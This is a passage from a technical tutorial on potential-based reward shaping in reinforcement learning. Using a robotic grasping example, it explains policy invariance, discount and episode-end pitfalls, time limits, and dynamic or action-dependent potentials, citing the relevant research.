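The direct ride to the goal earns 106 with shaping and 97 without. If the bicycle goes forward and back once on the way, it earns 104 with shaping and 95 without. The gap is 9 in both cases. This agrees with the theorem, although the potential at the start is 0 and −Φ(start) would seem to promise a gap of zero. The explanation is that the goal has a potential of 9 instead of zero. Without discounting only differences in potential count, so subtracting 9 from all five numbers changes no reward, and it makes the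 goal zero and the start −9. (A bicycle that shuttles for ever breaks the condition that every policy reaches the terminal state, but its total falls without limit under either reward, so it is no threat.)

People often explain the theorem by saying that a cycle earns no shaping reward. That is true of the toy bicycle, and Parr is careful to state it only for γ = 1. With discounting it is generally false. A loop of T steps that leaves from state s and comes back to it earns

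(γᵀ − 1) × Φ(s)

which is zero only if Φ(s) is zero. In the grasp example a hundred steps of hovering earn −0.57. Nor do loops always lose. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from the shaping, but if Φ(s) is negative the formula comes out positive.

Negative potentials are ordinary. Parr suggests one for the task of balancing a pole on a cart, equal to minus the pole's angle from upright. If the cart holds the pole steady at 0.1 radians, about six degrees, the shaping reward is 0.99 × (−0.1) + 0.1 = 0.001 at every step, so the cart is rewarded for keeping the pole tilted. If it does this forever, the rewards add up to 0.1 after discounting. It would get the same total from that position by bringing the pole upright or letting it crash, since the total is always −Φ(start), so holding the pole tilted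 only spreads that total over more steps.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, corrects the slogan in this way. Steps around a cycle may carry positive shaping rewards, but the theorem rules out a policy doing better than the others because of those rewards.

The previous section's hovering bonus of 0.1 for each step beside the object is the same as the shaping reward from a potential of −10 there, because 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. That potential would also give a reward of 10 for any attempt, successful or not, because the episode ends and the potential rises from −10 to zero. Hovering forever would then be worth 10 and attempting would be worth 10 + p, so attempting would correctly be worth more. A designer who gives only the 0.1 bonus has, in effect, implemented half of a potential-based reward and omitted the reward of 10 for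 ending the episode.

### Whether anything else is safe

The necessity half of the theorem says that any shaping reward that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment, though it may not in others. The proof takes such a reward and constructs a small environment where the best policy changes. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a version of this construction and extends the theorem to potentials that depend on a learner's whole history.

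We pick a resting state, in which nothing further happens, and define Φ(s) for every other state s as minus the total shaping reward for going straight from s to the resting state and staying there. If F were potential-based, it would equal γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) for every transition from a state s₁ to a state s₂. Since it isn't, F must differ from that value for some particular s₁ and s₂. We suppose that F is larger there, by an amount Δ.

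Suppose the robot is in s₁ and has two actions. One goes straight to rest, and the other goes to s₂ first and then to rest. Going straight to rest earns −Φ(s₁) in shaping reward. The detour earns F(s₁, s₂) − γΦ(s₂), which is larger by exactly Δ. Suppose also that Δ is positive and that the task reward is Δ/2 higher for going straight to rest than for the detour. Then going straight to rest is better by Δ/2 under the task reward, but the detour is better by Δ/2 under the shaped reward. If Δ is negative, the same argument works with the two actions' roles swapped.

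A bonus of 3 for each step forward, with no penalty for stepping back, can change the best policy even when the robot's only choice is to stop and receive 1.5 or step forward and receive nothing. Stopping is better under the original reward, but the bonus raises the reward for stepping forward to 3, which makes it the better choice.

The necessity half therefore shows only that a bonus that is not potential-based changes the best policy in some possible environment, which may not be the one a given robot works in. In the grasp example, a hovering bonus of 0.005 is not potential-based, but it is safe for this arm if the grasp always works, because it is below 0.01, the threshold at which hovering becomes better than grasping. It stops being safe when the grasp works less than half the time. Unlike potential-based shaping, such a bonus is safe only if the robot grasps reliably enough, which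 may not be true early in training or on a different object.

Ng, Harada and Russell say in their abstract that other transformations may lead to worse policies unless one makes further assumptions about the problem. Despite this qualification, Bahrpeyma finds that people take the theorem to mean that every useful shaping signal must be potential-based.

The 1999 proof assumes the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, so any state might follow any other. That assumption is odd for a gripper that moves at most a few centimetres per command. But Jenner and colleagues prove that knowing which transitions are impossible mostly doesn't make other additive rewards safe. If the designer knows nothing else about the dynamics, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only additive reward that is safe for every task, provided that whenever a state has two possible next states,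 different actions could lead to them.

Showing that the bonus of 0.005 was safe took more specific knowledge, namely the actual probability of success and the size of the task reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) is one of several works that identify wider classes of reward change that preserve the optimal policies for particular dynamics. A designer will rarely know the dynamics of a manipulation task with contact and slipping well enough to use such results with confidence.

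### Which potential to choose

The theorem holds for any bounded potential, even a useless one. A constant potential gives the robot no guidance, and one that rises as the gripper moves away from the object guides it in the wrong direction, but neither changes which policy is best. Shaping changes the optimal value from V\*(s) to V\*(s) − Φ(s), which suggests aiming for Φ = V\*, so that the optimal value is zero in every state.

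A robot trained on this reward would hardly need to look ahead. The average shaped reward for taking action a in state s would be

average over s′ of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′) ] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

which is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. The immediate reward alone would identify the best action. Parr makes the same point with value iteration, a method that computes V\* by applying the Bellman equation over and over from a first guess of zero. With Φ = V\* the first guess is already right, and the method finishes in one pass.

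If V\* were already known, the robot would not need training, so the practical advice is to choose a potential that approximates it. The 1999 experiments show how rough the approximation can be and still help. Klassen describes two of them.

In the simpler experiment, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. An attempted move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction, so from most cells a move towards the goal makes about 0.8 cells of progress on average. The number of steps still to go is then roughly the distance divided by 0.8, which gives the potential

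Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal, in cells along the grid) / 0.8

Under this potential, a step that lands one cell closer to the goal earns −1 + 1.25 = 0.25, and a step that lands one cell further away earns −2.25. Averaged over the slips, an attempt to move towards the goal earns about zero and an attempt to move away earns about −2. This one-line formula produces the same pattern as a perfect potential. Ng, Harada and Russell also tried half of Φ₀, as a designer might who got the direction right but the scale wrong. An attempt to move towards the goal then earns about −0.5 and an attempt to move away about −1.5, so the immediate reward still favours the right direction.

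The other experiment adds four numbered flags that the agent has to pick up in order before it goes to the goal. Distance is a poor guide here, because the next flag may lie in the opposite direction from the goal. They used a potential that counts subgoals instead:

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals that the agent has reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The potential starts at −0.9t and rises by 0.2t with every flag. The 0.5 presumably reflects that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. They tried a more finely tuned estimate as well. Their abstract reports that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials like these can reduce learning time substantially.

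Grid worlds are an easy test because the agent knows its exact position and the designer can estimate the value of every cell by hand. Still, the subgoal potential carries over easily to manipulation, with reaching, grasping and lifting in place of flags. The important difference is that an arm can lose a subgoal after completing it. If n counts the stages currently complete, dropping the object lowers the potential and cancels the shaping reward from the grasp.

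A measure of progress can be a poor estimate of value, however. In the grasp example, the progress score beside the object is 0.9, but the optimal value there is only p. If p = 0.1, the ideal potential is 0.1, and with it an attempt earns zero on average and a step of hovering earns −0.001. With a potential of 0.9, an attempt earns −0.8 on average and a step of hovering earns −0.009. The theorem still holds, because the hovering arm loses 0.009 at every step and eventually does worse than if it had attempted the grasp. But the immediate reward now favors hovering, so the arm has to learn the long-run returns before it can learn to attempt the grasp.

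### The same thing as a head start

Wiewiora's research note shows that, for a common class of learning algorithms, potential-based shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting values. Suppose two robots learn by Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate of Q for each state and action, and corrects one entry after each step. One robot receives the shaping reward and starts with some table Q₀. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts at Q₀ + Φ, so every action in state s begins with an extra Φ(s).

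After a step from s to s′ with task reward r, the shaped robot corrects its entry in proportion to the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other robot has no shaping terms in its error, but its table entries are larger by Φ:

r + γ max over a′ of ( Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ) − ( Q(s, a) + Φ(s) )

The two expressions are equal, so both robots make the same correction. Their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s) afterwards, and the same argument applies at the next step. In the grasp example, with Φ = 0.9 and Q₀ = 0, a step of hovering gives the shaped robot an error of −0.009. The other robot starts with 0.9 for both actions, so its error is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9, which is also −0.009.

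This assumes that both robots have the same experiences. Wiewiora then shows that they will choose their next action with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between action values within a state. Adding 0.9 to the values of both hovering and attempting therefore doesn't change the probabilities. Greedy choice meets this condition, and so do the two most popular ways of exploring, ε-greedy (which occasionally takes a random action) and soft-max (which favours actions with higher values without always taking the highest). The result extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods.

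The equivalence helps explain policy invariance. Under its usual conditions, Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any starting table, so adding Φ to the initial values can affect how the robot learns but not the policy it ends up with. Because of this equivalence, Wiewiora advised simply putting the potential into the initial values and leaving the reward alone when the states are few enough to list in a table.

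Robots that learn from joint positions or camera images store their values in neural networks instead of a table. Correcting the value of one state in a network also shifts the values of others, so the difference between the two robots need not stay at Φ. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for exploration rules that depend on the absolute size of the values. Lidayan and colleagues say that people express prior knowledge as an extra reward partly because it is awkward to put into a network before training. Wiewiora had suggested that shaping might still offer some benefit when the states are continuous.

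## Discounting, episode ends and time limits

The proof of policy invariance holds only if the reward program uses the learner's discount factor and the potential is zero once an episode is over. Programmers can break either condition without noticing, because the faulty code looks right and often still trains a working robot. In the grasp example, either mistake can bring back hovering.

### Progress gains without the discount

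Many robot systems reward the plain gain in progress at each step, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no γ in front of the first term. This looks as safe as potential-based shaping, since a robot that moves forward and then back loses what it gained. But the learner discounts these rewards like any others, so the first three steps contribute

First step: Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

Second step: γΦ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

Third step: γ²Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

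Here Φ(s₁) comes in with weight 1 and goes out with weight γ, which leaves (1 − γ)Φ(s₁). In the same way Φ(s₂) leaves γ(1 − γ)Φ(s₂), and so on. If the potential is bounded and the episode never ends, the total is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [ Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + … ]

The robot can't change −Φ(s₀), but it can increase the bracketed term with every step it spends in a state of high progress. *Robo-Dopamine* derives this result, calls it the "semantic trap", and reports that real robots stalled in it.

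In the grasp example, hovering keeps the progress score at 0.9, so it earns no reward however long it lasts. A successful attempt raises the score to 1 and a failed one lowers it to 0, so an attempt with success probability p is worth p − 0.9 on average. If progress is the only reward, the arm should attempt a grasp only if p exceeds 0.9. Adding a task reward of 1 for success raises the value of an attempt to 2p − 0.9 and lowers the threshold to 0.45. An arm that would succeed in 40% of attempts still maximizes its total reward by hovering forever, which gives a task return of 0 instead of 0.4.

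Another way to see the fault is to split the plain gain in two:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is potential-based and harmless. The remaining term is a bonus for the robot's position, worth 0.009 for each step beside the object. Raising γ doesn't help. At γ = 0.999 the bonus shrinks to 0.0009 per step, but the effective horizon is ten times longer, so hovering forever still earns a discounted total of 0.9 from the bonus.

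*Robo-Dopamine* concludes that the robot will stagnate "rather than completing the task", which is broader than the mathematics supports. If the grasp is certain to work, an attempt earns 0.1 in plain progress and hovering earns nothing, so finishing is still better under this reward. Stalling is better only when something lowers the return from finishing, such as the risk in the grasp example or a temporary loss of progress. Suppose an arm holding an object at progress 0.9 has to put it down and take a better grip, which drops the score to 0.5 for k steps, after which success is certain. In plain progress this earns −0.4 + 0.5 × 0.99ᵏ, which is negative once k reaches 23, or just under a second at 40 milliseconds per step. With the task reward added, the return stays positive for a dip of up to about 131 steps. Potential-based shaping sets no such limit, because the return from finishing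 always exceeds the return from stalling by the same amount as under the task reward.

### One discount factor, used twice

Including γ in the shaping reward fully fixes the problem only if the learner uses the same γ. If the reward program uses a different value g, the shaping reward contains an extra (g − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. Rewarding plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is the case g = 1.

This can go wrong when a policy issues commands in chunks of, say, ten and the learner treats each chunk as one decision. Over ten steps the potential-based rewards add up to γ¹⁰Φ(after) − Φ(before), so the right factor is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If the program keeps 0.99 while the learner discounts by 0.904 per chunk, hovering forever lowers the arm's return by only 0.094 instead of 0.9. With the potential set to zero after the episode ends, making an attempt is then the better choice only if p is above about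 0.81.

A shaping discount factor lower than the learner's makes the arm hurry. Suppose the learner uses 0.999 and the shaping code uses 0.99, and the arm could raise its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 by spending 100 steps lining up the grasp. Under the task reward alone, lining up is better, with a discounted return of 0.45 against 0.1 for grabbing at once. With the mismatched shaping added, grabbing at once scores higher, at −0.8 against about −1.22 for lining up.

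The discount factor γ must also change with the control rate, in both the learner and the reward. *Robo-Dopamine* sets γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of a time step and λ is a fixed rate of discounting per second. If a robot goes from one command every 40 milliseconds to one every 20, γ needs to rise from 0.99 to about 0.995. Hovering at a potential of 0.9 then gives a shaping reward of about −0.23 per second at either rate.

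### What the last state leaves behind

If the shaping reward uses the same discount factor γ as the return, the discounted shaping rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends at step T, the first term remains, and it depends on the state that the robot's actions have led to.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can make the worse action look better. In its example, the agent starts in a state with a potential of zero and chooses between two goals. One has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so shaping favors the goal with no reward for any γ above about 0.1. Setting Φ to zero at the state where a trajectory ends fixes this. The same state can keep its usual potential in trajectories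 that pass through it without ending.

Grześ's conference slides list three easily confused rules for shaping at a goal state. Ng, Harada and Russell required the shaping reward for leaving the goal to be zero, which constrains little because nothing happens after the goal. Grześ's own doctoral thesis had proposed setting the shaping reward for entering the goal to zero. Only the third rule works. It sets the potential of the goal to zero, which usually makes the last shaping reward negative.

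The thesis rule fails because it moves the leftover back one step, to the potential of the second-to-last state. Suppose an arm starts at potential zero and can set up a grasp in two ways, each taking one step. Reaching straight for the object brings the arm to a state with potential 0.9, from which a grasp works one time in ten. Pushing the object against a wall first brings the arm to a state with potential 0.3, from which a grasp works six times in ten. The grasp attempt then ends the episode. The table gives the expected returns.

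| Way of setting up | Task reward alone | Last shaping reward set to zero | Potential set to zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight reach, p = 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Push to the wall first, p = 0.6 | 0.594 | 0.891 | 0.594 |

Current systems handle episode ends differently. *Event2Reward* (2026), which learns to predict task progress for both simulated and real robots, uses the prediction as the potential and sets it to zero in terminal states. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long manipulation tasks, instead sets the shaping reward itself to zero on terminal transitions and timeouts, as in the middle column. It also reduces the shaping weight linearly during training, which should shrink the distortion.

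Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode preserves the difference in reward between success and failure, though the small final reward for success can seem wrong. An arm that succeeds from a potential of 0.9 receives 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on its last step, while one that fails from the same potential receives −0.9. The difference is exactly the task reward of 1. A learned progress model makes it more likely that the final potential will be mistakenly left above zero, because the model will naturally give a picture of the finished task a score near 1. Bahrpeyma stresses that with a learned potential the programmer has to impose the zero explicitly.

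Forgetting to set the final potential to zero is sometimes harmless, which may be why people still make the mistake. If every success leaves a potential of 1 and every failure leaves zero, the leftover term is γ times the task return. With γ = 0.99, the shaped return is then 1.99 times the task return, minus Φ(start), and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The proof in *Robo-Dopamine* sums over infinitely many steps and so doesn't cover episode ends, but a nonzero final potential at success alone would do little harm there. The ranking can change when an episode can end without success while the potential is high, as it can when time runs out.

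### An arm cut off by the clock

Suppose that the program stops the episode after a fixed number of steps and computes the last shaping reward like all the others. An arm that hovers until the end keeps its potential of 0.9. With n steps left, its shaping rewards from now on add up to 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.9. An attempt is worth p − 0.9, as before, if true endings have a potential of zero. The arm should therefore attempt only if

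p > 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ

The threshold is about 0.006 with 500 steps left, which hardly matters. It rises to about 0.33 with 100 steps left, about 0.81 with ten, and 0.89 with one. Under the task reward alone, it is always zero.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends Grześ's formula from the start of an episode to every step within it, and the thresholds show why that matters. A designer who checks the leftover only from the start of a 1,000-step episode will find it negligible. But an arm early in training may use most of the episode to reach the object, so that it comes to its first grasp with few steps left and a low chance of success.

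These thresholds assume that the arm can tell how many steps remain. Most policies see only the scene, and to them a cut-off looks like chance. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent staying in one state for a whole episode of T steps will perceive a 1/T probability of termination there. For an arm that hovers through episodes of 100 steps, the learned value v of hovering settles where

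v = −0.009 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v

with the second 0.99 being the apparent chance that the episode goes on. This gives v ≈ −0.45, so an attempt looks better only if p exceeds about 0.45. The arm no longer becomes more timid as the end approaches, but it is too timid all the time.

### Endings and interruptions

How the program should handle the cut-off depends on the purpose of the time limit. Some tasks end at a deadline, such as catching a part before a conveyor carries it away. Running out of time is then a true ending, so the potential should be zero. Pardo and colleagues argue that the policy also needs the remaining time as an input, because the best action may depend on it. When they gave the PPO algorithm this input on 19 simulated control tasks, performance and stability improved significantly. A one-legged hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

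More often the time limit is a convenience. The experimenter resets the scene every few hundred steps so that the robot sees varied situations, even though the task has not ended. For this case, Pardo and colleagues use bootstrapping, which replaces the rewards still to come with the learner's own value estimate for the next state. The temporal-difference rule does this at every ordinary step, with the target r + γV(s′). The learner should keep using this target when a reset interrupts the episode, as if the episode had continued, and use r alone only when the task truly ends.

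The potential has to match this choice. If the learner bootstraps, the potential must be kept, because it cancels the −Φ that shaping adds to the state's value estimate. The next table shows the value of one last step of hovering under each combination, for p = 0.1 and an accurate value estimate. By comparison, an attempt is worth −0.8.

| Potential at the cut-off | No bootstrapping | Bootstrapping |
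|---|---|---|
| Left at 0.9 | −0.009 | −0.801 |
| Set to zero | −0.9 | −1.692 |

The correct entry is −0.9 for a real deadline and −0.801 for an interruption, which is what the arm would earn by hovering for one step and then making an attempt. Leaving the potential in place without bootstrapping makes hovering look far better than it is. Setting the potential to zero and also bootstrapping subtracts the potential twice. That wouldn't cause hovering, but it would penalise any behaviour under way when the experimenter resets the scene, including careful alignment of a grasp. *AtomicRL* cancels the last shaping reward at timeouts, which matters little if the learner bootstraps there, since for a hovering arm this omits only the −0.009.

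Pardo and colleagues' experiments did not use potential-based shaping, but they show how much correct handling of an interruption can matter. With bootstrapping, the hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or two hours. In a task closer to manipulation, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another, with a reward of 1 for each. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, about enough for one target, and tests lasted 1,000. PPO with bootstrapping drastically outperformed the standard version. In a grid world where the learner reused stored experience, performance fell quickly as the store grew under the usual treatment of timeouts, and bootstrapping nearly removed the effect.

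Bootstrapping depends on the value estimate, which is poor early in training. If every episode starts from the same position and stops after a few seconds, the robot may never visit the states that the estimate is supposed to summarise, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting positions. They also extend the method to any early stop that the environment did not cause, which on a real robot would include an operator pausing it to tidy the table. A safety stop is harder to classify. If the program always halts when the gripper leaves the workspace, the robot gathers no experience from beyond the boundary to correct its estimate, and an overly optimistic estimate could lead it to cross the boundary repeatedly. Treating the stop as a true ending, with a potential of zero, seems safer.

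### Without discounting

Setting γ = 1 removes the first problem of this section, because plain progress and potential-based shaping become identical, but it makes the second worse. The leftover Φ(s_T) is now undiscounted, so an arm with a standing potential of 0.9 at the time limit should attempt only if p exceeds 0.9, however many steps remain.

Grześ shows that without discounting, the terminal potential need not be zero, provided it is the same constant C at every ending, since every policy's return then shifts by the same amount, C − Φ(start). Klassen's toy bicycle, with its goal potential of 9, is an example. With discounting, the terminal potential adds γᵀC to the return, which depends on the episode's length T. If γ = 0.99 and C = 1, this is 0.90 for an episode of ten steps and 0.37 for one of a hundred, so the robot gains by ending early, even through failure. Adding a constant to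 the whole potential can therefore change which policy is best, unless the terminal values stay at zero.

The undiscounted theorem also requires every policy to reach an ending. In the grasp example, an arm that hovers never reaches one. With γ = 1, hovering earns exactly zero shaping reward forever, while an attempt earns p − 0.9 even with terminal potentials at zero. The arm therefore hovers unless p exceeds 0.9, although the reward formula contains no error. A time limit that counts as a true ending restores the guarantee, because a hovering arm then loses its 0.9 when the limit arrives. The arm can now attempt the grasp at any time before the limit with equally good results, but if it waits, it needs to observe the remaining time to avoid missing its last chance. Pardo and colleagues found that PPO without this information often diverged drastically at γ = 1, and their hopper learned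 to stay in place and collect the bonus for not falling over.

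## Potentials that depend on actions, on history or on what has been learned

The 1999 theorem covers a potential that gives each state one fixed number. Engineers often start with a dense reward that guides the robot well but can be exploited, and they want to make it safe. Rewriting it by hand as a potential can lose information. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues give an example in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). An expert wants to encourage the same action in two states, so the expert gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so it no longer encourages the action.

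Several methods therefore let the potential depend on more than the state. In all of them, the later potentials still cancel when the shaping rewards are added up, leaving minus the potential at the moment the robot chooses an action. This remaining term does not change which action is best if it is the same for every action the robot could take next.

### Advice about actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave potentials to pairs of states and actions, so that a designer can mark an action as promising. The shaping reward becomes

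F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the robot's next action. The rewards now add up to −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions:

Q under R + F = Q under R, minus Φ(s, a)

A robot that picks the action with the highest shaped value can therefore pick the wrong one. Adding Φ(s, a) back to the learned values before comparing them corrects this.

In the grasp example, suppose the designer encourages grasping with a potential of 0.5 for an attempt and 0 for hovering, and the grasp works one time in ten. An attempt earns 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on average, while hovering forever earns 0. Without the correction, the arm hovers, which is the opposite of what the designer intended. Adding the 0.5 back makes an attempt worth 0.1 again, so the arm attempts the grasp.

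The advice still helps because, like an ordinary potential, it lets the robot start from the designer's opinion and revise it with experience. This works for algorithms that compare action values, but not for PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and so has no comparison where Φ can be added back.

### A potential that changes during training

Earlier proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. That would exclude a progress model that engineers keep retraining on the robot's own attempts. They showed that the optimal policy survives if the reward for each step is

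F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential in use when the robot leaves s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the one in use when it arrives in s′. The next step subtracts Φₜ₊₁(s′), which the previous step added, so the terms cancel as before.

Suppose retraining lowers the score beside the object from 0.9 to 0.5 during the arm's first step of hovering. With the correct pairing, that step earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.405 and each later step earns −0.005. The discounted total for hovering forever is −0.9, the same as if the score had stayed at 0.9.

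If both terms of each step use the same version of the model, the first step earns −0.009 and each later step earns −0.005, for a total of only −0.504. By waiting for the revision, the arm avoids about 0.4 of the penalty for an immediate attempt. A robot can't foresee a single retraining, but if retraining regularly lowers the scores of states in which it stalls, it could learn that stalling increases its reward.

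The guarantee also depends on what makes the potential change. If the potential follows a fixed schedule, adding time to the state is enough to preserve the guarantee. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored experience, the guarantee applies only to a much larger process that includes them, and Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance for the original task. Freezing the potential for the last part of training avoids this problem, because the ordinary theorem applies from then on.

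### Converting an arbitrary reward, and the flaw

Harutyunyan and colleagues combined both extensions to convert any reward that depends on the state and action. The hovering bonus shows the idea. A potential of −10 beside the object pays 0.1 for each step of hovering, and −10 is also the value of hovering for ever if each step *costs* 0.1. So to reproduce a designer's reward R†, the program can learn the value function of −R† and use it as the potential. That value function satisfies, on average,

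Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and moving the terms around gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

The left side is the shaping reward, and the right side is the reward the designer wanted to give. The program learns Φ alongside Q, at a higher learning rate, and combines the old and new potentials in the shaping reward as Devlin and Kudenko require.

An action-dependent potential normally needs the correction described above. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the right correction was Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training. If all potentials start at zero, there is nothing to add back, and the robot can pick the action with the highest shaped value.

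Their experiments seemed to support this. In a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, they rewarded every move right or down. When they added this reward directly, the learner found a rewarding cycle and got worse at reaching the goal over time. With the conversion, it learned much faster than a learner with no advice. The conversion also beat the alternatives at balancing a pole on a cart, where the advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole leaned.

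There is reason to doubt this result, however. If the shaping reward comes to equal the designer's reward on average, the robot is training on the task reward plus the designer's reward, the same combination that originally made hovering worthwhile.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the current potential. The initial potential Φ₀ is therefore the right correction only for the first action of training. Once learning has moved Φ away from zero, a robot that adds nothing back is acting on distorted values.

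In the grasp example, an arm that hovers learns potentials of −10 for hovering and 0 for attempting. The shaped values are then 10 for hovering and p for attempting, the same as with the raw bonus. Adding the current potentials back to these values gives 0 for hovering and p for attempting, so the arm attempts the grasp.

Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure in a two-by-two grid. The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and a deliberately bad expert gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. With the published conversion, the learner never settled on the optimal policy, even when they raised the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. It did find the optimal policy when they added the current potential back. The 2015 experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only good advice.

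However, the corrected method learned more slowly with good expert advice than a learner with no advice. Rewarding an action lowers its potential, and Q takes time to reflect the change. Suppose the potential of a good action has fallen to −5 while Q still reflects rewards from when it was −2. Q is then 2 above the action's true value, the correction subtracts 5, and the action looks 3 worse than it is. The robot therefore avoids the actions that the expert recommended.

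### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues proposed leaving the reward alone. Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, learns Q from the task reward only and learns Φ separately from the advice. The robot then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the robot acts on the task values alone, so bad advice can't affect the final policy, provided enough training remains for Q to become accurate.

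This method found the optimal policy in the tiny grid despite the bad expert. With good advice it learned faster than the plain learner, slightly in the tiny grid and more clearly in the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task. But the fading schedule was tuned separately for each kind of advice. In the tiny grid, the best schedules removed bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who already knew whether the advice was good or bad would have little need for protection against bad advice.

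The schedule matters more when the advice is strong. With the hovering bonus as advice and p = 0.1, the arm compares 10ξ for hovering with 0.1 for attempting a grasp. If ξ falls to zero over 100 episodes, hovering looks better for the first 99. During those episodes the arm would practise grasping only through random exploration, and afterwards it would have to improve its grasp without guidance. Any dense reward that fades to zero early enough offers the same protection and has the same drawback.

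### Paying now and charging later

Another group of methods keeps the dense reward throughout training but subtracts it again within each episode. These methods come from research on intrinsic motivation, in which a program generates its own rewards to encourage exploration, usually for reaching unfamiliar states. Such rewards depend on which states the robot has already visited, so they don't fit the usual form of a potential.

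In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) give the extra reward as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtract all of it, scaled up to allow for discounting. At any point during the episode, the extra rewards change the remaining return only by the amount to be subtracted for rewards already received. The robot's next action can't change that amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

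The argument assumes that the episode ends and that the reward for a step does not depend on later actions. If the episode never ended, an arm could hover forever and keep its bonus. A reward computed from positions or earlier visits meets the second assumption. A score that a model computes from the whole attempt may not, because the robot's final actions can change the reward for earlier steps.

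The final penalty can become enormous. If the arm collects 0.1 per step for 100 steps and then attempts a grasp, the last step has to subtract about 17.3, because discounting reduces a penalty at that point to 0.37 of its full value in the return. After 1,000 steps of hovering, the penalty is about 232,000. The sums are correct, but no learning algorithm will cope well with a penalty of that size alongside a task reward of 1.

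Forbes and colleagues therefore generalised the method so that the program can cancel each reward after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. With a ten-step delay, the arm receives 0.1 for each of its first ten steps of hovering and about −0.011 for each step after that. With a one-step delay, it receives 0.1 for the first step and −0.001 for each step after that. A one-step delay is equivalent to using the dense reward, divided by γ, as an ordinary potential, which an engineer could also do by hand.

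Forbes and colleagues tested these versions in DoorKey, the grid world with a key, a door and a goal, and added a bonus for rarely visited cells. The results below are from the setting with the largest bonus.

| Extra reward | Steps to the goal after training | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | – |
| Bonus, never repaid | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Repaid at the end | Did not learn | – |
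| Repaid at the end, average bonus subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Repaid after ten steps | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| Repaid after one step | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

The unrepaid bonus taught the agent to reach the goal but also to dawdle on the way. Delaying repayment by ten steps removed most of the dawdling and kept the speed. Subtracting the average bonus helped the end-of-episode version because otherwise every episode ends with a large penalty, and the learner learns to assign low value to states near the goal. All the repaid versions have the same theoretical guarantee, but one never learned the task, so the guarantee helps little in choosing between them.

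The methods did worse on a harder problem. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards. When the exploration bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the agent never scored, and the researchers traced this to the exploding size of that final subtraction. Subtracting each bonus one step later did significantly worse than never subtracting it. Fading the bonus out worked well at first, but performance fell sharply as its weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

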